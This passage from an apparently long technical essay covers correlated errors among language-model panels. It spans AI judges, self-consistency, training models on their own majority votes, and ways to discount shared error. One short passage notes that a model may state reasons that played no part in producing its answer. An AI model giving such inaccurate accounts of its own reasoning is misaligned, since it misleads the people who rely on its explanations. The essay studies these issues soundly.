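| MATH-500 | 85.0% | 99.5% | 0.4% |
| OlympiadBench | 53.4% | 92.5% | 4.0% |
| GPQA | 13.1% | 76.9% | 3.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 48.0% | 70.2% | 14.3% |

On the two sets of AIME problems, all 16 unanimous answers were right. That is encouraging, but a panel whose unanimous answers were wrong 10% of the time would still get all 16 right nearly one time in five.

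The 3.0% for GPQA is six questions, and Liu examined each one. In two, the models were right and the grading program had rejected the format of their answer. In a third, they gave an energy per mole where the key gave the same quantity per gram. Only the other three are clearly mistakes. In one, all four models made the same wrong assumption about a particle accelerator and calculated 2,500 revolutions instead of 3,536. Strict grading may also help explain why the GPQA scores were so low overall.

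### A panel that beat its best member

In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) used a panel of 21 AI judges at Amazon to check product data. The judges were seven models, each given three differently worded sets of instructions. Each judge read a product description and decided whether a stated value, such as the colour silver for a laptop stand, was correct, incorrect or impossible to judge. The panel checked 12,726 artificial product listings in four languages.

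The errors of the 21 judges had an average correlation of 0.36, so the panel was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. It still scored 95.2%, compared with 92.1% for the best judge and 88.0% for the average one. Adding models helped more than rewording the instructions. Three different models with one set of instructions scored 91.8% on average, and one model with three sets scored 89.9%.

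Accuracy also rose with the share of judges who agreed. The recorded accuracy was 65.1% when fewer than half agreed, 98.8% when more than 85% did, and 100% when all 21 did.

These scores favour the panel because of how the researchers chose the correct labels. The program that wrote each listing also gave it a label, and the researchers accepted that label without review if the panel's majority agreed with it. The panel was therefore right by definition on 88.9% of listings. An expert chose the correct label for the other 1,416. On those, the panel was right 56% of the time (786 listings), the original label 33%, and neither 11%.

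Scarinci and colleagues partly addressed this by having an expert review 400 of the accepted labels. The expert rejected 12, none of them among the 100 on which the judges had been unanimous. This is good evidence that unanimous votes were reliable for this task. The rejections also imply that the panel's true accuracy was about 2 points lower than reported. The best judge's score would fall where it had made the same mistakes as the panel and rise where it had correctly dissented. The panel probably beat its best judge, but perhaps by less than 3 points.

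### When one model agrees with itself

A panel can also consist of repeated answers from a single model. Ding analysed 265,000 such answers, which 53 participants in a graduate computer science course had collected from three sizes of GPT-4.1. The participants asked a model each question 50 times. The questions came from GPQA, which gives four options per question, and AIME, where each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.

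Ding tested whether the majority answer was more likely to be correct when more of the 50 answers agreed. The rank correlation between agreement and correctness was between 0.20 and 0.59, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two always rise together. Agreement was therefore a weak sign of correctness.

The link between agreement and correctness was weakest for GPT-4.1, the largest model, on GPQA. At least 80% of its answers agreed in 77% of the results, but the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini gave less consistent answers but was slightly more accurate. Similarly, in a small test of three Claude models, Opus 4.7 was the most consistent, but Sonnet 4.6 was more accurate.

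Part of the agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled them on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, and its majority vote picked the same option, wherever it appeared, on only 35% of the questions. The sample is small, but the check is easy to repeat.

Agreement was more useful for saving money. Stopping once the answers agreed reduced the number of samples by 60% without increasing errors.

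To find out why a model's wrong answers agree so often, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, reanalysed the same data. They looked at sets of 50 answers in which the majority was wrong. For each set, they used the other sets on the same question to estimate how often the model chose each answer. They then simulated 50 independent draws with those probabilities and compared the simulated agreement with the real agreement:

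$$\phi = \frac{\text{average agreement in simulated sets with a wrong majority}}{\text{average agreement in real sets with a wrong majority}}$$

If $\phi$ is 1, a fixed preference for certain answers is enough to produce all the agreement. When GPT-4.1's majority was wrong on GPQA, about 86% of its answers agreed, and the simulation gave 79%, so $\phi$ was about 0.92. Spreading the errors evenly over the wrong options would have produced only about 38% agreement. Across the GPT-4.1 models, $\phi$ was 0.81 to 0.93 on GPQA and 0.59 to 0.78 on AIME.

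The gap on AIME may come from the participants' different instructions. If one person's wording led the model towards one wrong answer and another's led it towards a different one, combining their results would make the model's preference look weaker than it was in either set. Zhang and colleagues found that allowing preferences to vary between sets more than accounted for the gap. They also tested five open-weight models with one fixed procedure, and $\phi$ was close to 1 on both tests for all five. But the models and the procedure both changed, so we can't tell which change made the difference.

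Asking one model the same question more times therefore shows more precisely which answer it favours, but not whether that answer is correct.

### Why the results differ by task

Random errors would match half the time on a three-label task and almost never on AIME, but errors can still match when many answers are possible. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with open answers, Liu's panel was wrong on 2.7% of problems and unanimously wrong on 1.4%, so about half of its mistakes were unanimous. Faulty answer keys may account for some of them.

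A tempting wrong answer can matter more than the number of options. MMLU-Pro has ten options, but nearly a third of the unanimous answers on it were wrong. On the Colombian questions, if models had erred at random among the three wrong options, their wrong answers would have matched a third of the time, compared with 87% in the study.

When models differ in skill, their majority vote can be less accurate than the best model, even when their errors are independent. For example, if one model answers yes-or-no questions with 90% accuracy and two others with 60%, the majority is right 79% of the time, because the two weaker models can outvote the stronger one. If all three were 90% accurate, the majority would be right 97% of the time. The best model in the Colombian study was 16 points above the average member, whereas the best product judge was only 4 points above. This may be one reason why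 voting beat the best member of the product panel but not the best model in the Colombian study. The number of effective votes doesn't explain the difference, since Kohli's panel on AlphaNLI had almost as many as the product panel and still lost to its best judge.

The correct answer to a mathematics problem doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but the correct answers for MNLI and the tutoring excerpts are human judgments. If all the models interpret a label differently from the people who set the standard, adding more models only strengthens the majority for the models' interpretation. It isn't always clear whether the models or the people are mistaken. But disputed human labels can't explain every poor result, because the best judge also beat the panel on RewardBench, where the correct choices were fixed in advance.

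## Training models on their own consensus

A panel's wrong majority answer misleads whoever reads it. If developers also train a model on majority votes, the model can learn the mistake and let it affect later votes. Developers still have a good reason to try this, because rewarding a model for correct answers requires an answer key, and nobody has one for many new or difficult questions.

### How the training works

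Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the questions it has to answer, without a key. Each round has four steps:

1. The model answers a question 64 times, with settings that let its answers vary.
2. A program finds the most common final answer. This becomes the pseudo-label, which the training treats as correct although nobody has checked it.
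3. Each answer gets a reward of 1 if it matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it doesn't.
4. The training procedure adjusts the model's weights to make rewarded answers more likely and the others less likely. The next round starts from the adjusted model.

To save computation, the last step uses only 32 of the 64 answers. It compares each reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{average reward}}{\text{standard deviation of the rewards}}$$

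If 18 of 32 answers match the pseudo-label, each matching answer gets a push of +0.88 and each of the others gets −1.13. If all 32 match, every push is zero, so training on that question does not correct a unanimous wrong answer.

Suppose the model's most likely answer always wins the vote, and each update multiplies the odds of that answer by 1.5 while the other answers keep their relative shares. In case A, the right answer starts with 45% of the samples and no other answer has more than 30%. In case B, the right answer starts with 30%, one wrong answer has 40%, and the rest of the samples are scattered among other answers.

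| Updates | Case A: right answer | Case B: right answer | Case B: leading wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 30% | 40% |
| 1 | 55% | 25% | 50% |
| 2 | 65% | 20% | 60% |
| 5 | 86% | 8% | 84% |
| 10 | 98% | 1% | 97% |

The model starts out only somewhat better at the first question than at the second, but ends up almost always right on the first and almost always wrong on the second. In practice, training covers many questions at once, and what a model learns from one can change its answers to another.

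### Why it often helps

Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the majority votes among its own answers. Its accuracy rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on the AIME 2024 competition problems and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, but fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on the science questions in GPQA. In *CoRE*, Mehrish and Vascon (2026) repeated the method with seven models on six sets of questions. Across the 42 combinations, the training raised accuracy by 20.4 percentage points on average and lowered it in only two.

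A majority vote is usually more accurate than a single answer, so training a model to match its own votes should make its single answers about as accurate as the votes. The models in the 2025 study exceeded that level. On AMC, another mathematics competition, a small Qwen model's single-answer accuracy after training was more than 20 points above that of its original majority vote. This is possible because each round of training uses new votes from the improved model, and because methods learned on questions where the majority was right can help on others. Training on one benchmark also improved scores on benchmarks the model hadn't trained on.

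Scattered errors also limit the damage from a wrong pseudo-label. Suppose 5 of 32 answers share a wrong result, 4 are right, and 23 are wrong in various ways. The vote rewards the wrong 5 and fails to reward the right 4, but the other 23 correctly get nothing, so 72% of the rewards are correct. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". At the start of training on AIME 2024, 92% of the rewards were correct even though only 37% of the pseudo-labels were.

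The 92% is less impressive than it sounds, because the model answered only about 13% of these problems correctly. A rule that never gave a reward would have been right about 87% of the time, and the model would have learned nothing from it.

Some of the improvement probably isn't better reasoning either. Before training, a small Qwen model solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems and 36.3% of the medium ones, so something other than difficulty was holding it back. Training cut its answers to the easiest problems from about 2,300 tokens to about 600, so it may just have learned to finish them. In the 42-way comparison, Mistral-Nemo went from 3.3% to 24.6% on GPQA, where guessing among the four options would score 25%, so it had probably learned to give its answer in a form the grading program could read. Gorbett and Shirazi note in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*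 (2026) that Shao and colleagues (2025) improved Qwen's mathematics models even with random rewards.

### How a wrong majority takes over

The lucky hit disappears when errors concentrate on one answer. *TRUER* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 32 answers, of which 18 share the same wrong result, 10 are right and 4 are wrong in other ways. The majority vote rewards all 18 shared wrong answers and none of the right ones, so only the 4 other wrong answers out of the 32 are scored correctly. The update then makes the shared wrong answer more common and more likely to win the next vote.

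*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) describes the same loop and adds that the model becomes less able to correct itself once the wrong answer dominates. Liao and colleagues found that the share of questions on which the majority answer is wrong rises sharply with difficulty. This fits earlier results from Zuo and colleagues, who trained a model separately on each difficulty level of MATH-500. The gain was 45.4 points on the easiest problems and 16.8 on the hardest.

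Liao and colleagues also tested training on majority votes outside mathematics, using puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The training lowered a small model's accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%.

A model's accuracy can also rise while its rewards get no better. Shen and colleagues checked the rewards in one run on MATH-500 and found that 94.7% were correct early in training and 94.2% at the end. By then, 82% of the errors were rewards for wrong answers, which reinforce the model's mistakes.

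### Sampling noise and systematic error

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* that taking more samples corrects only one of two kinds of error in the pseudo-labels.

Take a yes-or-no question that the model answers correctly with probability $q$. Let $B$ be 1 if the answer it favours is wrong ($q$ is below one half) and 0 if it is right. Let $V$ be the probability that the majority of $m$ samples differs from the favoured answer by chance. The probability of a wrong pseudo-label is then

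$$U = (1-B)\,V + B\,(1-V)$$

and the sampling noise $V$ shrinks exponentially as the number of samples grows:

$$V \le e^{-2m(q-1/2)^2}$$

If $q$ is 0.6, increasing the number of samples from 9 to 65 reduces the chance that the majority is wrong from 27% to 5%. If $q$ is 0.4, the same increase raises that chance from 73% to 95%. More samples therefore make the pseudo-label worse when the model gives the wrong answer more often than the right one, because the right answer is less likely to win by chance.

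Wang and colleagues' limit on the trained model's error includes the share of questions on which the model favours the wrong answer. More samples or more training questions of the same kind don't reduce this share. They say that such errors generally can't be identified without outside supervision, because a decisive vote looks the same whether the answer is right or wrong. To deal with the noise, their method makes more cautious updates when the vote is close. It matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of 30 comparisons.

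### Remedies that use only the model's own answers

Researchers have proposed many ways to improve the pseudo-labels. A survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), warns that training signals become more vulnerable to correlated errors as they depend less on independent evidence. Each remedy should therefore be judged by what new information it adds. *MS-TTRL* (2026) observes that most methods still rely on how often the model gives each answer.

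CoRE, the method Mehrish and Vascon propose, also uses the model's confidence and the similarity of its written reasoning. It links samples that give the same answer, with stronger links where the reasoning is similar and the model was confident. It then looks for the group whose samples support one another most, so a coherent minority can win. Without the confidence scores, 8 right answers could beat 24 wrong ones only if their links were about 3.3 times as strong. With the difference in confidence that Mehrish and Vascon observed, the right answers could win even if their links were slightly weaker.

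CoRE raised accuracy by 21.7 points on average, compared with 20.4 for plain voting. On GPQA, it did 7.5 points better than voting with one model but 4.6 points worse with another. The method depends on the model being more confident when it is right, which may not hold for a misconception that appears in many of its training documents.

Du, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Consensus*, take a second vote after disturbing the model. They make a temporary copy, train it for one step to avoid the words it was most confident about, and sample again. If an answer has shares $p_0$ and $p_1$ in the two votes, its score is the harmonic mean

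$$\frac{2p_0p_1}{p_0+p_1}$$

A wrong answer that falls from 60% in the first vote to 10% in the second scores 0.17 and loses to a right answer that stays at 30% and scores 0.30. But if the wrong answer keeps 40% in the second vote, it scores 0.48 and wins. An 8-billion-weight Qwen model trained this way on about 14,000 mathematics problems averaged 50.9% on eight benchmarks, compared with 50.2% for plain voting and 53.5% for training on true answers. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their method can reinforce an error when both votes favour the same wrong answer.

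*What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards only answers with a strong consensus and also trains the model away from unlikely answers. This helps when a weak consensus is mostly noise, but not when the consensus is strong and wrong, as GPT-4.1's often was on GPQA.

### Evidence from outside the model

Liao and colleagues bring in outside evidence by running code. A second model turns each solution into a short Python program, and if the program's output matches the solution's answer, that answer counts as five votes instead of one. In the earlier example of 18 wrong answers and 10 right ones, if 1 of the wrong answers and 5 of the right ones pass the check, the wrong answer gets 22 votes and the right one gets 30.

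Checking answers with code beat plain voting in all 15 comparisons of a model and a benchmark. On AIME 2024, a small Qwen model scored 20.8% with code checks and 15.8% with plain voting. About half of that gain didn't need code, since a second model that only read the solutions raised the score to 18.3%. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so these differences are uncertain. The results on the logic puzzles are stronger evidence. Plain voting had lowered accuracy there, but it rose to 78.5% when Liao and colleagues checked the answers with a program that tests whether a set of logical statements is consistent.

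Running a program based on a solution's own steps can expose a slip in arithmetic, but the program may repeat a wrong assumption. Such a check might well miss the wrong assumption about a particle accelerator that four models shared on GPQA.

The TRUER method uses a small set of questions with known answers, kept separate from the questions the model later trains on. Shen and colleagues train a second model on this set to score solutions from 0 to 9, giving extra weight to wrong majority answers and correct minority answers. The scorer then checks the most common answer to each new question. If it rejects that answer, it checks the second most common, and if neither passes, no answer gets a reward.

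On 92,160 answers from one training run, the scorer cut reward errors from 5,100 to 3,365. It removed 73% of the rewards for wrong answers but also withheld rewards from more correct answers. The trained models beat plain voting in all nine combinations of model, scorer and benchmark.

Both the known answers and the scorer's own ability seem to contribute to this success. In one test, training on the known answers reduced the share of wrong answers that the scorer accepted from 52% to 18%. But when a model with 1.7 billion weights trained on AMC problems, a scorer of the same size added only 1.0 point over plain voting, while one with 4 billion weights added 3.3.

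### Do other models count as outside evidence?

Other models are a cheaper source of evidence than people. Liu found that the average correlation between errors was 0.68 among repeated samples from one model, 0.52 among models from one family and 0.47 among models from different families. By the formula for effective votes, unlimited samples from one model are worth at most about 1.5 independent votes, and unlimited models from different families at most about 2.1. Other models therefore add some new information, but much less than the same number of independent votes would.

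Liu also tested models' consensus as a training signal. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, a model writes several solutions to each training problem and then trains on those that pass a test. Liu kept the solutions whose answers matched the consensus of other models. For models with 1.5 and 7 billion weights, this recovered most of the improvement from training with true answers.

How well training on consensus works should depend on the subject. When Liu's panel was unanimous, it was almost always right on MATH-500 but wrong nearly a third of the time on MMLU-Pro. A model trained on the unanimous MMLU-Pro answers would learn those mistakes, and comparing its answers with those of the other models wouldn't reveal them.

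Open-ended requests have no single answer to count, so Gorbett and Shirazi instead use a reward based on cross-model entropy. A second model, the verifier, calculates the probability that it would have generated each token of a response. A token with a probability of 50% gets a reward of $\log 0.5$, or about −0.7, and one with a probability of 1% gets about −4.6. The training thus favours responses to whose tokens the verifier gives high probabilities.

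They trained a Qwen model with half a billion weights in this way and had GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 compare its responses with those of the untrained version. Counting ties as half a win, the trained model won 70.0% of comparisons when the verifier came from Google's Gemma family and 63.0% when the verifier was a copy of the model itself. It still won 55.8% when the verifier had random weights, so some of the improvement did not come from the verifier's knowledge.

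The gap between 70.0% and 63.0% may be due more to the verifier's ability than to its independence. The best Gemma verifier was several times larger than the Qwen model, and the smallest Gemma verifier performed worst of all the verifiers with real weights. The judges were also language models and may share the verifier's preferences.

Gorbett and Shirazi acknowledge that the reward measures how unsurprising a response is, not whether it is correct. When asked whether the Facebook corporation had changed its name, one model trained this way began its answer with "No" and then gave the company's current name as Meta Platforms. Similarly, a verifier that had learned the meaningless phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" from web text would reward another model for using it.

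Like distillation, training a model on other models' answers makes later agreement between them less informative. If a developer trains a model on the answers that three others share and then adds it to a panel with those three, its votes on those questions mostly repeat theirs.

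## Methods for discounting shared error without an answer key

A vote that mostly repeats other votes should count for less, but it is hard to know how much less when nobody has the correct answers.

### Why votes alone can't reveal a shared error

Suppose three models learned about medicines from the same reference book. They answer four yes-or-no questions, each about whether a pair of drugs is safe to take together. In world A, the book is correct. World B is the same except that the drugs in question 1 are dangerous together, and the book wrongly calls them safe.

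| Question | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Truth in world A | Truth in world B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 2 | no | no | no | no | no |
| 3 | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 4 | no | yes | no | no | no |

The votes are identical in worlds A and B, but the majority is right on every question in A and wrong on question 1 in B. Any calculation that uses only the votes must therefore give the same answer to question 1 in both worlds, and that answer is wrong in one of them. Adding models or questions doesn't help, because a larger table of votes also fits more than one answer key. *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that when errors are correlated, models' own signals can't reliably separate a unanimous right answer from a unanimous wrong one.

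A method can do better only by assuming something that makes one explanation of the votes more likely, or by using information other than the votes. Even adjusting for question difficulty relies on an assumption about what makes questions difficult.

### Estimating reliability from disagreements

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to measure errors in patient records when the true response was unavailable. Their method estimates how often each observer gives each wrong answer. For a panel of models, let $\pi_k$ be the share of questions whose correct answer is $k$, and let $\theta_m(j \mid k)$ be the probability that model $m$ answers $j$ when the correct answer is $k$. The method starts with provisional answers, usually the majority's, and alternates between two steps:

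1. Estimate every $\pi_k$ and $\theta_m$ as if the provisional answers were correct.
2. Use those estimates to calculate new probabilities for the answers to each question, where $v_m$ is model $m$'s vote:

$$P(k \mid \text{votes}) \propto \pi_k \prod_m \theta_m(v_m \mid k)$$

This can correct for a model that says "yes" too readily, which a plain majority vote can't. But multiplying the probabilities assumes the votes are independent once the correct answer is fixed.

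A bloc of related models breaks that assumption. Suppose a panel has three copies of a model that is right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time. The copies always win the vote, so their answers become the provisional answers. Measured against those answers, the copies appear to be right every time, while each of the better models appears to be right only 66% of the time ($0.9 \times 0.7 + 0.1 \times 0.3$). Further rounds can't correct this, so the method's answers are right 70% of the time. If the three copies counted as one vote, the majority would be right about 94% of the time.

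Torrance (1994) found that methods of this kind for evaluating medical tests show the same pattern, typically underestimating the error rates of dependent observers and overestimating those of independent ones.

Knowing each model's true error rate isn't enough to correct for shared error. Suppose two copies of a model that is right 70% of the time say "yes", and an unrelated model that is right 80% of the time says "no". If the copies were independent, they would contribute odds of $(7/3)^2$, or 5.4, in favour of "yes", against 4 for "no". But the second copy adds no evidence, so together they contribute only 7/3, or 2.3, and "no" is the better answer. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) proves that such reversals can happen when two of three models share training data.

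*CARE* (2026) allows for hidden causes of agreement other than the truth, which could include a shared bias toward long answers. This is more realistic, but someone still has to decide which hidden cause is the truth, because the votes alone can't be used to identify it.

Dawid and Skene's method can still improve slightly on majority voting. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested it on four models' answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. It scored 90.1%, compared with 89.3% for the majority and 90.4% for the researchers' own weighting method. On about one question in eight, however, at least two of the four models chose the same wrong option. On those questions, the majority was right 17% of the time and the researchers' best method 25%. This result shows that reweighting recovers little when models share an error, although selecting questions this way guarantees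 the majority a low score.

### Asking voters to predict the vote

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes the "surprisingly popular" rule. Each voter gives an answer and predicts how everyone else will vote, and the rule picks the answer that gets more votes than the voters predicted.

Many people think that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, because it is large and famous. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg often also know that most people will get it wrong. Suppose voters are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital, and 80% vote "yes" and expect 95% to vote "yes", while the other 20% vote "no" and expect 80% to vote "yes". The average prediction for "yes" is $0.8 \times 95\% + 0.2 \times 80\%$, or 92%. The correct answer, "no", is surprisingly popular because it gets 20% of the vote when the average prediction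 was 8%.

Asking voters how confident they are isn't enough. Prelec and colleagues show this with imaginary voters who reason perfectly about two questions, whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is:

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share voting "yes" | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of "yes" voters | 67% | 67% |
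| Confidence of "no" voters | 83% | 83% |
| Average predicted share of "yes" votes | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | no | yes |

Both questions have the same votes and confidence levels, so only the predictions can separate them. In tests with people on 490 items, the rule made 21% fewer errors than majority voting.

The surprisingly popular rule has worked less well with language models. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues asked five open models to answer yes-or-no questions and to predict what percentage of language models would say "yes". They collected 125 votes per question on four sets of questions. Neither this rule nor any of four other voting rules consistently beat a single answer. According to the paper's main text, the rule chose the wrong answer 80% of the time on 35 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The appendix instead reports large gains from the rule on those questions,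 but the scores it lists for individual models, 8 to 29%, fit the main text better.

In *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, Shuo Liu found that the rule was about one percentage point less accurate than majority voting when four models judged 871 items from code reviews. But the rule gave better estimates of how likely each answer was to be right, so it may be more useful for setting confidence than for choosing answers.

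Ai and colleagues calculated the predictions from how often the models' answers had occurred together on other questions. The rule did worse than majority voting for all 16 panels they tried on MMLU, but better for 15 of 16 when the models chose the better of two chatbot replies. Part of that success may come from breaking ties, since four voters with two options often split evenly and the researchers settled tied majority votes at random.

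The rule needs a minority that answers correctly and predicts that the majority will answer incorrectly. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that panels of language models rarely contain such a minority. Their models were much better at predicting one another's answers than at identifying correct ones. If every model's only information about bixonimania, an invented eye condition, comes from the fake reports, the panel has no informed minority.

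*On the Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models* (Naman Goel, 2023) applies a similar idea within a single model. The method divides the probability a model gives an answer after the question by the probability it gives the same answer after only a question mark. Asked which Dutch city houses the government, a model might favour Amsterdam because people write about it so often, and the division reduces that advantage over The Hague. With older models, the method raised accuracy on TruthfulQA by up to 24 percentage points. The method corrects for how common an answer is in general, so it may not help when a falsehood is common in answers to that particular question.

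### Testing for common ancestry

One way to discount agreement among related models is to identify which models are related. Zhu and colleagues do this by testing the models' weights. The order of the units within a network's layer is arbitrary, because shuffling them along with their connections leaves the output unchanged. Networks trained from separate random starting points therefore have unrelated orderings. But when a developer makes a new model by training an old one further, the 17th unit in a layer usually still resembles the old model's 17th unit. The researchers pair each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, then check whether the paired units' positions match more often than expected by chance.

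This trace survives a lot of training. The test linked the mathematics model Llemma to Llama 2 despite the 750 billion tokens of further training between them. A second test works after someone has shuffled a model's units or changed its design. It identified which layers of Llama 3.1 8B became layers of the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

A positive result is a good reason to count two models as closer to one vote, as climate scientists do with related models. A negative result is much less informative, because it doesn't rule out shared data or distillation.

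Outsiders can test commercial models only by their behaviour. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues gave models 10,000 strings of random characters and made them choose A, B, C or D after each one. Some pairs had agreement scores as high as 0.35, where 0 is chance. The strings had no correct answers, so these pairs must share some habit of choosing. The test doesn't show whether the habit comes from data, design or post-training, or how much it affects answers to real questions.

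### Rephrasing and neighbouring questions

Another approach is to ask the same question in several ways. If an answer changes when someone reorders the options or puts spaces between the letters of a word, the models' agreement on the original version is weak evidence.

In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) went further by asking about related facts. They started with 995 questions that a Qwen model had answered correctly in all 30 attempts. When they added misleading context, such as other models agreeing on a wrong answer, its accuracy fell to 33.8%, so perfect consistency had not meant that the answers were stable. Models that see one another's answers before voting may therefore agree because some of them have switched away from a correct answer.

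Their measure, neighbour consistency, combines how often a model is right about the original fact, $p_0$, with how often it is right about $m$ related ones:

$$S = p_0\,(p_1 p_2 \cdots p_m)^{1/m}$$

If a model is always right about who held an office, but right only 90% and 40% of the time about two related facts, the fact about the office scores $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.4}$, or 0.6. Under pressure, accuracy fell less on facts with high scores. In one Qwen model, it fell by 16.0% for the highest-scoring third or so of facts and by 25.7% for the lowest-scoring third.

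This measure needs an answer key because it counts correct answers about the related facts. Without one, a user could still check whether a model's answers are consistent with each other. A contradiction shows that at least one answer is wrong, but a detailed falsehood can also be consistent. For example, a fake medical report can describe symptoms, causes and treatments that all match.

### Comparing stated reasons

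Models that give the same answer may cite different evidence for it. *Do Four LLMs Think Independently?*, a small study posted on an online forum, asked Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Grok to judge six claims and give three pieces of evidence for each. The four models gave the same verdict on every claim, but their evidence had an average word overlap of only 0.138, where 1 means identical wording. With that number, the formula for effective votes gives $4/(1 + 3 \times 0.138)$, or 2.83.

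The result is suggestive at best. The formula requires a correlation between errors, which word overlap does not measure. Two models can describe the same experiment in different words, or cite two review articles that both rely on it. The study also warns that the models may have invented some of the evidence.

A model may cite real evidence that played no part in producing its answer. For example, it can report carrying the 1 when it added the numbers another way. This matters less if readers check the stated reasons themselves. If one model cites a clinical trial and another cites a separate laboratory result, and both exist and support the answer, the answer has two pieces of evidence in its favour, however the models reached it.

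### Measuring shared error on a labelled sample

A more dependable method is to get correct answers for some of the questions and measure how often the models share mistakes on them. Suppose experts label 400 questions, two models get the same 80 wrong, and they give the same wrong answer on 48 of those. Their wrong-answer agreement, the measure Kim and colleagues used, is 60%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Counting how often unanimous answers are wrong is even simpler. If a random sample of 300 unanimous answers contains no errors, the true error rate for such answers is probably below 1%.

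A labelled sample can also show which answer is usually correct for each combination of votes, as in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026). If models A and C answer "yes", B answers "no", and B was right on 30 of the 40 labelled questions with that pattern, the method chooses "no". It doesn't assume that the models err independently, but the number of possible patterns on yes-or-no questions doubles with each added model, from 8 with three models to 8,192 with 13. A small sample would not contain most of those 8,192 patterns.

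In *Learning to Trust the Crowd*, Kallem (2026) instead trained a program to use general features, such as how similar the models' answers were. Using about 800 labelled questions from each of four benchmarks, the program beat the majority vote of three small models by 8.1 percentage points and the best single model by 4.6. However, Kallem reports using 1,000 questions from TruthfulQA, which has only 817. If some questions appeared in both training and testing, the reported gain is too high.

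Labels can also improve methods that don't require them. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used 400 human labels to set the starting estimates for Dawid and Skene's method. For any method, the labelled questions must resemble the questions of interest, since a sample of school mathematics won't show how often models share errors about drug interactions.

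### Checking the answer itself

For a single important question, it is often better to check the answer than to analyse the votes:

| Check | Cost | What it can settle | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading primary sources | Minutes to days | What a law, record or study says | The source is wrong or missing |
| Running code | Usually seconds, plus the time to write it | Calculations and how a program behaves | The code repeats a wrong assumption |
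| Experiment | Hours to years, sometimes at great expense | How the physical world behaves | Chance, or a faulty measurement |
| Machine-checked proof | Often a lot of work to state the problem formally | Mathematical claims | The formal statement differs from the question |

The source has to be primary, because several models that search the web can all find the same false page, just as they can all learn from it in training. The original 1959 article is better evidence about "vegetative electron microscopy" than any number of model votes. Running code works well for checking a multiplication, and developers already use code to check the answers that models train on. Experiments can overturn a consensus that the literature supports, as research on bacteria did for stomach ulcers. In a machine-checked proof, a program tests every step against fixed rules of logic, so it doesn't matter how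 many models found the argument convincing.

These checks can reject a shared wrong answer without supplying the right one. If every model on a panel proposes the same wrong answer, there is no correct answer to select.

Checking only the questions on which models disagree saves work but misses every unanimous error. *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning* suggests that agreement can even be a warning sign that a question needs evidence, tools or a person. When checking everything would take too much work, a practical compromise is to check the disagreements, a random sample of unanimous answers, and every answer that could do serious harm if wrong.

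Some questions have no such check. Nobody can look up the outcome of an election before it happens. No experiment can show what would have happened if a war had ended differently, and lost records may leave a historical event permanently uncertain. Evidence also can't settle how much weight freedom deserves against safety. Prelec and colleagues propose using their rule on some of these questions, such as historical counterfactuals, but nobody can verify its answers to them.
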